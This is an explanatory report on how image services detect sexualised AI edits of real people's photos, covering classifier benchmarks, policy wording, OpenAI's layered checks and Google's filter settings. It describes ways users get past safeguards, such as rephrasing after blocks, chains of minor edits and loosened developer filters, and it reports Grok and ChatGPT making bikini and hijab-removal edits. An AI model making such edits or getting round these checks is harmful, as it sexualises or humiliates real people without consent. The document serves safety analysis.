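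Putting someone from an office photo into swimwear is a large sexual change even though the result contains no nudity, while a corrected beach photo may show a lot of bare skin without any sexual change. Without the original upload, an output check can't distinguish these two edits, so any threshold that blocks swimwear to stop the abusive edit also blocks the harmless repair.

### Nudity classifiers

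Image services had nudity classifiers before they had models that could follow a written policy. One early example is the safety filter of Stable Diffusion. The filter converts a finished picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content. CLIP, the model that does the conversion, learned from captioned images to give similar embeddings to a picture and to words that describe it. The filter also holds a fixed embedding for each of 20 sensitive concepts, among them "nude", "sex" and "porn", according to Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*. It then measures how closely the picture's embedding *x* matches each concept's embedding *c*:

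similarity = (*x* · *c*) / (|*x*| |*c*|)

If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the filter blocks the picture. Suppose the threshold for "nude" is 0.20. A beach photo might score 0.18 and pass, while a photo of two wrestlers might score 0.21 and fail. (These numbers are invented.)

A body-part detector like NudeNet instead searches the picture for particular regions, such as genitals, and labels each one it finds. The provider can then decide which labels matter, and might block exposed genitals but allow a man's bare chest.

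Qu and colleagues tested both tools, along with several others, on about 10,000 images that they had labelled by hand. Some came from the web and the rest from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with 60% precision and 90% recall would score 0.72. These are some of the scores for sexual images:

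| Classifier | Real-world images | AI-generated images | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

The Stable Diffusion filter and NudeNet both did worse on AI-generated pictures. MultiHeaded, which its developers trained only on generated pictures, did better on them. This matters for an output check because every picture it tests comes from a model. The gap may be smaller today, since many of the generated pictures that fooled the classifiers looked like art, whereas a modern photo edit is supposed to look like a photo.

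Some of the apparent errors may also reflect disagreement about what is unsafe. The annotators agreed only moderately across all categories, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that could read images, scored highest, but classifying 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. Its overall score was 0.61 when the researchers asked only whether an image was safe, 0.68 when they added definitions of unsafe content, and 0.71 when they also told it to ignore its own definition.

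In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) judge a "nudification" edit by whether the result is sexualised, looks natural and leaves the person recognisable. To measure sexualisation, they combine a measure of exposed skin with detections from NudeNet, which researchers still use to measure nudity. Their score uses only the edited image. This works because all 648 synthetic people in the test start in a long-sleeved shirt and jeans, so any bare torso must come from the edit. A hosted service can't assume that uploads start this way, since a photo of a swimmer on a beach would get a high skin score before any edit.

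The other two measures, image quality and facial likeness, are also less useful to a service. A badly made nude still sexualises the person, and a rule that applies regardless of who is pictured doesn't require a recognisable face.

### Models that follow a written policy

A nudity classifier has its definition of "unsafe" built in. Xu, Pan and Chen (2025) argue in *SafeVision* that classifiers with fixed categories often make mistakes because they match visual features without reasoning about what the picture means. Safety reasoning models are supposed to avoid these mistakes by taking the definition as text input.

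Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, trained such a model in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that reads images and text. Qwen tended to leave sexual or violent details out of its captions, so the researchers had a more permissive model restore them and then trained Qwen on the fuller captions for about 100,000 images. In the second stage, they gave the model an image and a policy and rewarded it when its verdict matched the correct label.

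On UnsafeBench's sexual images, the first stage, learning to describe what was in the picture, raised the F1 score from 35.5 to 87.0 out of 100. The second stage raised it only to 89.0.

Following a new policy proved much harder. To test it, Piao and colleagues took images that broke a rule and used a Google image editor to change only the offending part. Human annotators then labelled the original and edited versions under five policies, from one that allowed every image to one that forbade even a kiss. The best version of their model (not the one that scored 89.0 on sexual images) averaged 49.4, against 48.7 for the Qwen model they started from. Under the policy that allowed every image, it still flagged 46% of them.

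*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in many other models. The study paired 265 images with different sets of rules, so that almost every image was acceptable under some rules and forbidden under others. For example, one medical policy allowed exposed nudity only in medical or educational settings, while a strict family policy never allowed it. On the study's main measure, a model gets credit only if it correctly changes its verdict on the same image when the rules change.

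| Model | Score for changing the verdict correctly (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Piao and colleagues' model (reinforcement learning only) | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 |

Song and colleagues' own model, which they trained on pairs of policies that lead to opposite verdicts on the same image, did best in the comparison. But on policies unlike those in its training, it got 69.9% of verdicts right, while Gemini got 78.3% and people about 90%. These scores cover violence, drugs and other subjects as well as nudity.

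These results suggest that a provider should retest a safety reasoning model after each policy change, even if the model doesn't need retraining. If OpenAI or Google added "swimwear counts as undressing" to a policy, the model might keep applying the old policy.

### Judging the photo and the instruction together

In both studies, the model judges whether a single picture breaks a policy. It isn't given an instruction to edit the picture, so neither study tests whether a moderator can recognise a sexual change.

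A sexualised edit can result from a harmless photo and an instruction with no sexual words, such as an office photo and "dress her for the pool". *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests models on combinations like this, where the image and the instruction each look innocent. GPT-5 produced harmful content in 29.0% of the editing cases and Gemini 2.5 in 51.6%, according to a panel of AI judges whose ratings closely matched people's. These figures cover every type of harm in the test, and both models date from 2025, so the figures don't measure how often today's models produce sexualised edits.

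Lee and colleagues describe users reaching a harmful image through a series of edits that each look minor. A service that compares each result only with the previous version will detect only small changes, so it has to keep the original upload and compare each result with that.

Comparing the edited photo with the upload also can't detect a change that someone made before uploading it. A provider may therefore want to keep a nudity classifier as well and refuse to edit any explicit upload, even though this would turn away a photographer who wants to remove dust marks from a nude study.

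A policy for edits needs some lines that a policy for single images can do without. One workable set would be:

- The rule covers any photorealistic person in the first upload, and the moderator compares every result with that upload.
- An edit may not newly expose genitals, buttocks or breasts, or make them visible through fabric.
- An edit may not replace ordinary clothes with underwear or swimwear.
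- An edit may not add a sexual pose, act, prop or bodily fluid, however much the person is wearing.
- An edit that leaves the clothing and pose alone is acceptable even if the upload shows a lot of skin.
- A stated medical, artistic or commercial purpose either changes the verdict or does not, and the policy spells out which.

A service could apply such lines by adapting Song and colleagues' method of labelling images. They had three models record facts about each image, such as exposed body parts, sexual suggestion or a medical setting, then used a fixed rule to label the image from those facts. A service could record the same facts for the uploaded photo and the edited version, and apply its own rule to the differences. For the altered office photo, "exposed genitals" would be "no" in both versions, but the clothing would change from a suit to a bikini.

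### Swimwear and underwear

Swimwear is the boundary that caused the most trouble in practice. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that in late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit real photos of women and children to show them in bikinis and in sexual positions.

In January, X said that Grok's account could no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). This could forbid any edit of a photo in which someone already wears a bikini, including colour correction of a beach photo, or only edits that put someone in a bikini. The events behind the announcement make the second reading far more likely, but a moderator working from the text alone could apply either.

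Naming garments also leaves gaps. A one-piece swimsuit or a gymnast's leotard covers more than a bikini, so it may or may not count as "revealing clothing". A rule about newly exposed parts of the body would cover unlisted garments, but applying it requires finer judgement. For example, changing a runner's shorts and sports top to a bikini exposes only a little more skin.

A bra and briefs can cover as much as a bikini, but most people would mind a stranger seeing them in underwear much more than in a bikini. The amount of skin showing doesn't capture this difference, so the policy has to mention underwear specifically.

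Services can't safely rely on a model to judge which edits are sexualised. In October 2026 The Guardian asked several chatbots to change the clothes of an AI-generated woman. Dnes.bg's *AI отказва да сваля рокля, но маха хиджаб*, a Bulgarian account of the test, reports that Grok refused to remove the woman's dress but said it could make a "less explicit" version, for example by replacing the dress with underwear. Grok only offered to make the edit, and the woman wasn't real, so the exchange doesn't prove that Grok would do this to an uploaded photo of a real person.

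The argument against banning all edits into swimwear is that people have ordinary reasons to want them. Someone planning a holiday may want to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it. But the service can't confirm that the photo shows her, and the same edit of a colleague's portrait is among the most common forms of abuse. A service could instead allow users to swap one swimsuit for another only when the upload already shows swimwear. That would help a shop with swimwear photos of its models, but not a holidaymaker who uploads a picture of herself in a jumper.

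### Edits that leave the clothes on

An edit can make a white shirt wet or thin enough to show the body beneath it. A list of the person's garments would stay the same, and a detector trained on bare bodies may miss the change, so the policy has to refer to what is visible through the fabric. Adding rain to a street photo is a harder case because the user probably wants only the weather, but the model may draw clinging clothes anyway. The request itself gives little reason to block it, so the output check has to catch the result.

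An edit can sexualise someone through pose or fluids without showing bare skin. It could put a fully dressed woman on her knees in front of a man, or add something that looks like semen to her face. NudeNet's labels don't cover either change. A moderator that assesses the whole scene is more likely to catch them, but it also has to recognise harmless images of yoga, childbirth or spilt yoghurt. Comparing the edit with the upload helps here too, since a yoga pose in the original photo is not a change.

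### Medical images, breastfeeding, fashion and art

A medical exception is easier to apply to viewing pictures than to editing them. A hospital may need to crop a photo of a breast or label a scar, and neither edit makes the photo more sexual. Simulating the result of breast surgery is harder to judge, because the edit alters a naked body even though the purpose is medical. An exception for photos of clothed people would be even riskier, because anyone can upload a photo of a colleague and claim the edit is for a medical textbook, even though a textbook could use a picture of someone else.

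Breastfeeding shows why nudity and sexual content need separate rules. Brightening a photo of a mother feeding her baby doesn't alter her body. If a user asks to turn a clothed portrait of her into a breastfeeding scene, the model has to invent her breast, and the rule against newly exposing the body should apply even though the scene isn't sexual. She can't control what the user later does with the picture.

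In fashion retail, the photo usually shows a model who has agreed to model clothes for sale. A lingerie shop may want to change her red bra to a blue one, which exposes no more of her body. If the shop uploads a photo of her in a dress and asks to show her in the bra, the edit undresses her, and her contract may or may not cover that. A provider judging from the images alone could permit only the colour change.

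Qu and colleagues found that the older filters often missed explicit nudity in an artistic style, and they call it an open question whether such content is unsafe. The answer is easier for edits of real people. If a user asks to turn a photo of a colleague into a nude oil painting, the result still shows her naked, even though it no longer looks like a photo. Services should therefore check the upload for a photorealistic person and check the result, in any style, for a sexual change. Restoring the colours of an old painted nude would not count, because the upload shows no photorealistic person and the edit makes no sexual change.

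### Religious dress

Removing a hijab exposes hair, which most nudity policies don't count as private. The woman in the photo may disagree.

Tenbarge's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* reports on WIRED's review of 500 images that Grok made between 6 and 9 January 2026. In about 5% of them, or roughly 25, users had either removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or added such clothing to her. Indian saris and modest Islamic clothing were the most common. The 5% includes both kinds of edit, so removals alone make up a smaller share. Tenbarge doesn't explain how WIRED chose the images, and the figure may not hold for Grok's output as a whole.

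Some edits that removed women's hijabs were plainly sexual. One user asked Grok to remove three women's hijabs and dress the women in revealing outfits, and Grok returned images of them in partly see-through dresses. Other edits uncovered only the hair. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against online abuse, told WIRED that such an edit "can be very sexualized, but isn't necessarily".

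One argument for treating every removal of a hijab or other religious covering as a sexualised edit is that the wearer has decided which parts of her body are private, and the edit overrides her decision just as removing a dress would. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues' broad definition of non-consensual intimate imagery fits this view. But taking off a hat or changing a hairstyle is among the most ordinary edits, and a classifier would have to tell a hijab from a winter scarf. The word "sexualised" may also fail to describe what is wrong with the edit. Franks describes it as a way for men to control how women look, which also fits the reverse case, as in 2024 when an account on X used AI to add clothes to women in photos and remove their tattoos. A separate rule on religious dress would probably fit these cases better than a wider definition of sexual content.

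Current services don't apply such a line reliably. In the Guardian test, ChatGPT and Grok both removed a hijab from an AI-generated woman but refused to remove a dress, according to Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women's images, Guardian finds*. ChatGPT's explanation was that removing the dress could expose her body. Gemini refused to remove the hijab, but produced a picture without it when the newspaper asked for a more "Western" look. When Arab News ran a similar test, all three services complied. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's veil, Dnes.bg reports. These were small tests by journalists, but the results for ChatGPT and Grok agree.

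### How the companies word the rule

A policy's wording determines which of these edits a moderator should refuse. OpenAI's image policy of July 2025 forbids edits of any real individual without their consent. X's announcement bases its rule on the type of clothing. Gemini gave a third version when it refused a request from the Guardian, saying it couldn't remove clothing or head coverings without the subject's consent. That was a chatbot's explanation of a single refusal, so it is weaker evidence of Google's policy than a published rule would be.

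| Wording | Correct the colours of a beach photo | Put an office worker in a bikini | Remove only a hijab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's image policy, July 2025 | Needs consent | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| X's announcement, January 2026 | Unclear | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Gemini's explanation, October 2026 | Not covered | Needs consent, if changing clothes counts as removing them | Needs consent |

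OpenAI's wording is the broadest. It would forbid a user to brighten a group photo without the consent of everyone in it. ChatGPT must apply a narrower rule in practice, because in the Guardian test it protected the AI-generated woman's dress but not her hijab, and a consent rule would have treated the two alike. X's wording is easier to apply, but it doesn't mention poses, fluids or religious dress. OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment to The Guardian, so it is unclear whether they consider removing a hijab an acceptable edit or a gap in their checks.

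## OpenAI's layers of checks and their measured results

OpenAI's first rule was to refuse photos of people. For adults, it now accepts the photo and judges the edit. This is far more useful to customers, but it depends on checks that reliably recognise sexualised edits. OpenAI has published some figures on how well these checks work.

### From refusing photos to judging edits

DALL·E 2, the image generator OpenAI previewed in April 2022, could edit an uploaded picture from a written description, but it rejected any upload with a realistic face. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* and *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) both give preventing deceptive content as the reason. Neither post mentions undressing, though the ban would have stopped most undressing edits too. As worded, it would not have covered a photo of a body without a face.

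OpenAI lifted its ban on editing photos with faces in an email to users on 19 September 2022. According to Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022), people had told the company they missed trying outfits and hairstyles on themselves, and a reconstructive surgeon had used the tool to help patients visualise results. OpenAI wrote that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, political and violent requests. It still forbade uploading anyone's picture without their consent.

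Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) and Gizmodo confirm the email. OpenAI's own web post from the same month, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), is weaker evidence because it describes the stronger filters in similar words but does not mention faces.

OpenAI restricted uploads again when it released Sora, its video model, in December 2024. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), only a small group of early testers could upload images of people, and the company blocked nudity in those uploads. Before the launch, outside testers had shown that the filters needed strengthening, because users might turn harmless uploads into erotic videos or deepfakes. OpenAI therefore set stricter thresholds for uploaded images than for text prompts, and applied stricter moderation to uploads that included people.

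ChatGPT's image model of March 2025 accepted photos of adults from the start. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI promised "heightened restrictions" when images of real people were in context, with "particularly robust safeguards around nudity and graphic violence". But when it released its video model Sora 2 six months later, OpenAI again restricted uploads of photorealistic people, and it relaxed that limit only in March 2026.

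### The layers in March 2025

Suppose a user had asked the March 2025 version of ChatGPT to undress the colleague in the winter coat. The request could have failed at any of three points:

1. The chat model could refuse to call the image tool.
2. If it did call the tool, text and image classifiers could flag the prompt and stop the tool before it generated anything. OpenAI calls this prompt blocking.
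3. If the tool produced a picture, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a safety reasoning model could block it before the user saw it. OpenAI calls this output blocking.

OpenAI measured how much the first layer added to the other two. For erotic content, it used 364 test cases from human testers and 927 it generated automatically. The percentages below are OpenAI's, and the counts are estimates based on those percentages.

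| Test set | Cases without a violating image, prompt and output blocking only | Same, with chat-model refusals added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human testers (364) | 97.1% (about 11 failures) | 97.9% (about 8 failures) |
| Automated (927) | 99.0% (about 9 failures) | 99.2% (about 7 failures) |

The chat model's refusals prevented only a few more violating images and blocked more permitted requests, as a later section describes. The automated tests included conversations with and without uploaded images, but OpenAI did not report separate results for each.

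Software developers can skip the first layer, the chat model's refusal. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes two ways to reach the image models. The Responses API puts a chat model in front of the image tool, while the Image API sends requests to generate or edit a picture straight to the image model, so only the other checks can block them.

### What changed in Images 2.0 and 2.5

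OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), safety classifiers test each request before it reaches the image model. The safety reasoning model then checks the text and any uploaded images, and later the finished picture. In its March 2025 system card addendum, OpenAI described this model only as an output check. The new card doesn't list the chat model's refusals as a separate layer, although the chat model may still refuse.

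The card for Images 2.5, which comes in two sizes, is dated 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* describes Flare as the small, fast model and Sunburst as the base model, with better image quality. For both, a language model now makes the first check of the request.

OpenAI now lists a check that analyses uploaded images and prompts together, meant to find "potential malicious edits". This is the most important change for undressing edits because it could catch cases like the previous section's office photo with the instruction "dress her for the pool", where neither the photo nor the instruction looks suspicious on its own.

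OpenAI had used the idea in 2024, when one of Sora's filters gave a language model the upload, the prompt and the output together to detect "violating combinations across image and text". The filter could also compare the output with the original photo. However, OpenAI gave third-party content and deception as examples of what the filter looked for, and did not mention nudity.

The combined analysis described in the 2.5 card may be a new check or an improved version of an old one. The safety reasoning model in 2.0 already checked all text and image inputs, but OpenAI does not say whether it judged them together. OpenAI did not test the system with and without the combined analysis, so its contribution is unknown.

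### The API's moderation setting

Developers can choose how strict some of the filtering is. OpenAI's Image API reference page, *Create image*, lists two values for the "moderation" setting, "auto" (the default) and "low" ("less restrictive filtering"). MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::images edits*, the documentation for a third-party tool, lists the same setting for edits.

The "low" setting does not seem to turn the checks off, judging by one developer's account. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer complained that the safety system had rejected requests that ChatGPT always accepted, despite this setting.

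OpenAI doesn't explain on its reference page which rules become looser. The setting might raise the blocking threshold for violence and leave the one for sexual edits of real people unchanged, or it might raise every threshold a little. If the threshold for sexual edits rose from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, an undressing request that scored 0.85 would no longer be blocked. The system cards don't give separate results for "auto" and "low", so readers can't tell from them which thresholds change.

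According to the reference page, developers can also send an identifier for each end user, which OpenAI uses to detect abuse. Without one, OpenAI may find it harder to tell whether twenty refused requests from an app came from one person or twenty.

### How the Images 2.0 layers performed

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts it wrote to produce images that violated its policies, covering violence, sexual content and its other policy categories. In the standard mode, the model generated 3,112 images from these prompts. An automated grader judged each image ten times and, by consensus, classed 685 of them (22.0%) as violations.

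OpenAI next worked out which of those 685 images each layer would have stopped. The image layer caught 598 (87.3%) and the prompt layer caught 529 (77.2%). Sixty of the prompt layer's catches were images that the image layer had missed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Prompt layer caught it | Prompt layer missed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image layer caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
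| Image layer missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

Together the layers caught 658 of the 685, a combined recall of 96.1%. The other 27 images, or 3.9%, would have reached the user.

Two layers help most when they make different mistakes. If a miss by one layer had no connection with a miss by the other, the share of images that both missed would be:

(1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) = 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 2.9%

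That would be about 20 images, but the actual number was 27. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images the image layer also caught, but only 69% of those the image layer missed. This suggests that the two layers share some weaknesses, perhaps because cases that are borderline under the written policy are difficult for both. But the difference is only seven images, which is close to what chance could produce.

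OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the adversarial prompts led to a safe output. This figure is less informative about the checks, because 78% of the images were acceptable without any blocking. The same checks would have scored even higher on easier prompts.

### Thinking mode

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which adds reasoning and web search before the model generates an image. OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless images. The first run produced so few violating images that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect more.

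| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected misses if the layers were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed images as a share of all generated | 0.87% | 0.84% |

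The checks missed violating images about three times as often in thinking mode, but there were far fewer violating images, so those that got through made up almost the same share of all generated images in both modes. Recall could be lower even if the checks were no worse, because the remaining violating images would be harder to detect if the model had already turned the more obvious requests into harmless pictures. OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened, but the prompt layer's drop from 77.2% to 47.8% is consistent with it.

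The evidence of shared blind spots is also weaker here. Independent layers would have missed about 56 images, and the actual number was 58.

Making a photo-edit request safe might mean putting the colleague in a summer dress when the user asked for a nude. This would avoid the worst image, but someone else would still have altered her clothes. The test counts such a picture as safe if it meets OpenAI's policy.

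### Sexual content in the Images 2.5 test

The 2.0 card has no separate figures for sexual content. For Images 2.5, OpenAI ran a new set of adversarial prompts through Sunburst, Flare and Images 2.0, and sorted the results by policy area. Each prompt ended in a safe image, a block or an unsafe image that the user would have seen. For sexual content, the results were:

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
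| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

At first sight, Sunburst let through a quarter as many unsafe images as 2.0. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but all nine percentages fit a set of 193. In that case the last column stands for one image, two images and four images. (A multiple of 193 would also fit, but 193 is the simplest explanation.)

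That is too few to show an improvement. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems only on the prompts where their outcomes differed. Suppose Sunburst's single failure was on one of the four prompts that 2.0 also failed. That leaves three prompts, and Sunburst did better on all of them. If the two systems were equally good, a split this uneven would still occur with a probability of:

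2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

If Sunburst failed on a different prompt from those four, the probability rises to 0.375. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. OpenAI reports that no difference in unsafe images shown met that threshold in any category. With one failure in 193, the true failure rate for prompts like these could plausibly be almost 3%.

The system also relied on blocking much more for sexual prompts than for the rest of the test. For Sunburst, it blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, against 21.9% of all prompts. By contrast, 83.1% of violence prompts ended in a safe image. A failure of the checks would therefore probably matter more for sexual content. However, some of the blocks may have come before the image model drew anything, so these figures don't show how many explicit pictures it would have made.

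The figures from the two cards are not directly comparable. In the April test, 0.87% of the images that Images 2.0 made in standard mode violated policy and got past both layers. In the September test, 1.64% of prompts to Images 2.0 produced an unsafe image. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards in between, but a different set of prompts could easily explain the gap.

OpenAI's API reference lists two versions of Images 2.6, which came out after the September results. Those results may not apply to either version, because OpenAI limits its findings to the models and safeguard settings it tested.

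### Undressing edits and real traffic

Neither card has a separate result for undressing edits of uploaded photos. The "sexual" row for Images 2.5 may not include many of them, because OpenAI puts "compromising depictions of real people" and "image-based requests" under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. An undressing edit could belong in either "sexual" or "Other". In "Other", 1.64% of prompts to Sunburst ended in an unsafe image, but that figure covers very different kinds of request.

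The nearest published figures are for Sora 2, OpenAI's video model. OpenAI ran prompts from adversarial testing through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which generally means one not trained to refuse, and measured how much of the unsafe material the product's checks would block. They would block 98.4% of adult nudity and sexual content that used a person's likeness and 96.0% of such content that did not, which fits OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are stricter when real people appear. But OpenAI does not say how many prompts were in each group, and the tests covered videos, from a product that has since closed. The likeness tests may also have had little to do with removing clothes from an uploaded photo.

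OpenAI also did the grading with its own automated systems. Running the same grader ten times reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. For instance, if the grader and the safety reasoning model both miss that clothing has become see-through, the image counts as safe and never enters the recall calculation. The grader can also mark a harmless image as unsafe, so some of the 27 missed images may have been acceptable. The cards don't include the prompts or the images, so outsiders can't repeat the grading.

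The grader also applies OpenAI's policy, which may differ from what the person in the photo would object to. If the policy permits removing a hijab, that edit counts as safe in these tests.

A fixed set of prompts also can't measure what happens when someone keeps trying. OpenAI says that testers of the first Sora learned over many attempts which words triggered its safeguards, and tried other phrasings. They then used their most worrying results as starting points for videos that they could not have made with a single prompt. An abuser with a photo of a colleague can do the same until the provider closes the account.

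OpenAI has not published how often people ask ChatGPT for sexualised edits or how often they succeed. It warns that its test figures do not represent ordinary traffic. WIRED's December 2025 report, covered in the next section, shows that some bikini edits got through before Images 2.0, but not how many.

Even a low failure rate could mean many victims, because OpenAI's products make about 4 billion images a week. If one in 100,000 of these began as a request for a sexualised edit of a real person, a rate invented for illustration, there would be 40,000 such requests a week. The service would produce about 208 abusive images a week if 0.52% of those requests succeeded, and 1,200 if 3% did.

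## How Google and other hosted services handled photo editing

Google has published little that is comparable to OpenAI's failure rates, but its developer documentation describes what happens when a filter blocks a request and which filters developers may loosen. For smaller services, the best evidence comes from outside researchers who tested demos on Hugging Face and face-swap apps for phones. Most of the demos and apps had no working check.

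### How Google blocks a request

Google sells developers access to its image models through Vertex AI, a cloud platform. The current models are part of the Gemini family and are nicknamed Nano Banana. Google has been retiring an older line, Imagen. Firebase's *ImagenSafetySettings interface*, a reference page for app developers, gives June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date.

Suppose an app sends Gemini the portrait of the colleague in the winter coat, with a request to undress her. Google Cloud describes three ways for such a request to fail:

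1. The model refuses. The app gets a sentence of text and no picture, with the status code STOP. An ordinary finished reply has the same code, so a developer who counts only filter codes will miss these refusals.
2. A filter blocks the prompt, and the app gets a code for the reason.
3. A filter blocks the finished picture, and the app gets a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY or IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT.

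A blocked request can also come back with an eight-digit number that stands for a category of content. These are the categories most relevant to photos of people:

| Category | What the filter detects | What it filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | Sexual content | Prompt and result |
| Prohibited content | A request for prohibited content | Prompt and result |
| Child | A child, where the developer's settings or permissions don't allow one | Prompt and result |
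| Celebrity | A photorealistic celebrity | Prompt and result |
| People/Face | Any person or face, where the developer's settings don't allow one | Result only |

An undressing edit would presumably count as "sexual" or "prohibited content". Google's policy for generative AI forbids sexually explicit images and, separately, anything that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery. All these categories describe what is in a prompt or a picture, not a change from one picture to another. Google may compare the edited image with the upload without documenting it.

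The celebrity filter covers only celebrities, so it doesn't protect the colleague. It supplements the sexual content filter, which applies to everyone.

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* is clearer about uploads, stating that filters assess them as well as generated images. If a filter rejects the photo or the text, the app gets an error. Google's sample error message cites "sensitive words" and suggests rephrasing the prompt, although the photo can cause the same kind of error. That advice helps someone whose harmless request failed, but an abuser would also try rephrasing.

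Blocked results were easier to overlook, because an app could request four pictures from Imagen and receive two, with no explanation unless the developer had asked for the reasons.

Developers could also ask Imagen for safety scores, rounded to one decimal place, for categories such as "Porn" and "Violence". These covered the instruction, the uploaded photo and each picture that passed the filters. A developer could have compared the scores to look for sexual edits. In a hypothetical case where the upload scored 0.1 for "Porn" and the result scored 0.5, the increase would be suspicious even if 0.5 was too low for Google to block. The test would have been crude, because Google withheld the scores of some of its more sensitive filters and adding a bikini might barely change the "Porn" score.

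### What developers can change

Imagen had three filter strengths. The default blocked content that scored medium or higher, and developers could choose a stricter or looser one. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* warns that the loosest may increase "objectionable content".

Another setting controlled whether people could appear in the results. Developers could allow everyone, adults only (celebrities included), or no people or faces. By default, Imagen 4 allowed everyone, including children, while many older models allowed only adults. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* lists the same three choices in a later version of the programming interface. If the developer doesn't choose one, whether to draw people is left to the model.

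For some apps, the surest protection against undressing edits is a setting that blocks people from appearing in the results. A furniture shop that lets customers try a sofa in a photo of their living room doesn't need people in its results. The filter then only has to detect a person or a face, which is far easier than judging whether an edit is sexual, though it could still miss a headless torso. The setting doesn't suit apps that need to show people, such as one that restores old portraits.

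Google used to restrict edits involving people more tightly. In March 2025 carssifier-admi reported in *Image editing failed* that an attempt to edit an image on Vertex AI had returned an error message describing the "adults only" option as "not available to you". Someone replied on Google's forum that Google restricted the option. Edits involving people could therefore be blocked for a developer without approval before any filter checked them. The later documentation lists the option without that restriction.

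*Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, a post on Google's developer forum, suggests that developers can also adjust filter thresholds for the Gemini image models. The user had switched off several image filters, including the one for sexually explicit images, but Vertex AI still blocked a picture that the Gemini app accepted. The user suspected a bug, but the post includes no confirmation from Google.

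Another possible explanation is that some filters stay on whatever the developer chooses. For Gemini's text models, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* distinguishes filters that developers can configure from a fixed one that returns the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT. The image models have a code with nearly the same name, so they probably have a fixed filter too. If that filter covers undressing edits, loosening the other settings would do little harm, but if those edits fall under the adjustable "sexually explicit" filter, a careless developer could switch off much of the protection. It is unclear which filter covers them, or what OpenAI's "low" moderation setting loosens.

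Gemini app users don't get these settings. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* reminds them that the company's prohibited-use policy applies and asks them not to violate other people's privacy rights.

### What Google's model cards measure

Google publishes a model card for each of its models, similar to OpenAI's system cards. The newest Nano Banana entry in Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, is for version 2.1 and is dated 6 October 2026. This version replaced Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app, according to Clubic's French launch report, *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*. Google promotes the new version's more reliable masked editing, which a user might apply to a single garment.

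The card lists a score of 1,106 for keeping several characters consistent, against 978 for the model's predecessor. These are Elo ratings, in which a model gains points when its picture beats another model's in a direct comparison. Google acknowledges that a character's appearance may still change between the uploaded image and the result. All the scores are Google's own, and no independent test was available at launch.

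Better masked editing and more consistent characters also make undressing edits easier, so more depends on the filters.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the card for a smaller model released in June, shows how unevenly Google reports on the two subjects. It rates the model on ten kinds of editing, among them changes to characters, objects, text and doodles, and compares it with up to eight rivals and earlier Google models. On safety, it lists what Google did:

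- automated and human tests during and after training
- attacks by specialist teams looking for weaknesses
- checks by evaluators outside the development team
- a review before release

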